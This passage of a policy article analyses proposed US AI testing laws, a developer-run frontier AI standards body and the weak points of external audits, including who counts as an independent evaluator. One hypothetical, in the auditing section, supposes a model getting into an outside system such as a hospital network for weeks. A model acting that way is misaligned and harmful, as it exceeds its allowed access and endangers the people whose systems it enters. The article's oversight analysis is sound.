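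The bill that would change testing the most is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy before release. Officials, not developers, would choose the tests, and a company that refused to take part would pay at least $1 million a day. Even this bill sets no pass mark. It leaves the acceptable level of risk to be decided later and asks the department to propose a permanent system to Congress.

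Other proposals would override state AI laws. The result would depend on what replaced them, as it did with chemicals. If Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act without replacing them, American law would no longer require developers to publish a framework or follow it. If Congress copied SB 53 into federal law, companies would gain a single set of rules, and the public would lose little except the chance that a state might later pass something stricter. That chance matters because California and New York have both come close.

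### A standards body run by developers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set common rules for testing their own models. The idea became public in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States.

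Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American stockbrokers fund and the SEC supervises. The White House was considering something similar that July. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies wanted federal oversight too, but the plan stalled because a draft executive order did not get enough support inside the administration. The companies carried on without the government. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that the work was under way, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

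The group's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies have not said what it could do to a member that broke the rules. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they had looked at several well-known people for chief executive and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had not announced a launch by 6 December.

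Meta seems not to want AI companies to create their own standards body. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meta may have thought the body unnecessary, feared rules written by three competitors, or both.

The comparison with FINRA makes the Standards Authority sound more like a regulator than it would be. Almost any firm that sells securities to the American public has to join FINRA, so a broker can't escape a fine by resigning and staying in business. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, normally after asking for public comment. FINRA's board has more public members than industry members. A firm can appeal to the SEC against a punishment, and in 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The Standards Authority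 would begin with none of this supervision. The makeup of its board and its funding are also undecided, although its members would presumably pay.

There is still a good argument for it. The three companies employ many of the people who know how to test these models. They could agree on a method in weeks, while the European committee has spent more than three years on its standards. A common rule would also reduce the cost of being careful. If one developer tests for 30 days and a rival for ten, the careful company loses 20 days of sales. If both must test for 30 days, neither is at a disadvantage. Olson would expect three firms to manage such an agreement more easily than 30.

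The same agreement could hurt everyone outside it. A month's delay and a certified auditor are a small burden for Google, but perhaps not for a company with 40 employees. Stigler would expect an industry to use a regulator this way, to burden smaller competitors. Agreements between rivals to delay their products are suspect under American competition law, and government supervision might have given the companies in the agreement some protection from a lawsuit.

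The Council on Foreign Relations compares evaluators funded by the companies they evaluate with the credit-rating agencies of 2008, which took fees from the issuers whose bonds they rated. It also warns that the public won't trust a body that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. A board with a majority of public members, like FINRA's, may not be enough either, because those members' interests can drift towards the industry's.

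It proposes that funders outside the industry pay the people who define "safe" and "tested", while companies pay for shared testing equipment that any evaluator could use. This would keep most of the companies' expertise but end their control over what counts as passing. However, the plan needs an outside funder, and the government has not offered to be one. Without one, a developer-funded body may be the only organisation with enough money to write a common standard, and even a poor common standard could be better than three private ones.

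### What the promise of an outside auditor leaves open

The promise to hire an external auditor is the part of the accord closest to the independent safety standards most Americans told pollsters they wanted. An audit's value depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, what the auditor examines, what counts as failure and who reads the report.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | White House accord |
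|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | The developer, under state rules | The developer, if it uses one | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer | Not specified | Not specified |
| What does the auditor examine? | Whether the developer obeyed the law | Whatever the developer arranges | Whether internal controls work |
| What counts as failure? | Breaking the law, including the duty of reasonable care | Not specified | Not specified |
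| Who reads the report? | The public, with redactions, and the attorney general | The public learns how far outsiders took part | A committee of the board |

The accord therefore specifies who hires the auditor, the broad subject of the audit and one group of readers. As Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. The European code at least defines independence. Under the accord, two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit if the rules required accredited auditors, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

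Suppose a company's standard gives staff 30 days to investigate any case in which a model gets into an outside system. An auditor finds that staff investigated every case within 29 days and reports that the control works. The report is accurate, even though a model could have spent four weeks inside a hospital's network. The accord doesn't clearly allow the auditor to say that 30 days is too long, because that would mean judging the standard itself as well as whether the company followed it.

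Even auditors who were free to work as they chose would find AI systems hard to judge. Krywko explains in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. When a client objects to a finding, an accountant can appeal to decades of agreed rules, but an AI auditor who says that a model failed may have to defend the test as well as the result.

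Evaluators have tried to fill some of the gaps themselves. More than 100 researchers and other specialists signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) on 18 September, 11 days before the accord. They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. Under the conditions, the company being evaluated should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the result. The company could still pay for the work, so an evaluator might worry about being hired again.

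Anthropic has published the most detail about its choices. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. That goes well beyond the accord, which doesn't require anyone to publish anything. METR has said in the past that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so the question of who pays for them becomes a question about its donors.

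The same announcement named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic had announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Anthropic's models. This looks like the "significant commercial business" that the AI Evaluator Forum wanted to rule out. Anthropic's own test of independence is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could plausibly pass, because it earns about $70 billion a year and would survive without Anthropic. Both definitions sound sensible, but the choice between them determines whether a business partner can be an auditor. Under the accord each company makes that choice itself, and voters have not been asked about it.

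If the Standards Authority starts certifying auditors, it will probably have to adopt one definition or the other. A common rule would stop a company from seeking out the most lenient auditor. But the Authority, which three developers set up, would then decide who may audit developers.

California law could give the promise some legal force in the meantime. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company's framework says that METR will examine each major model and publish the findings, the company could be fined for not allowing it. The company could later remove the commitment, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.
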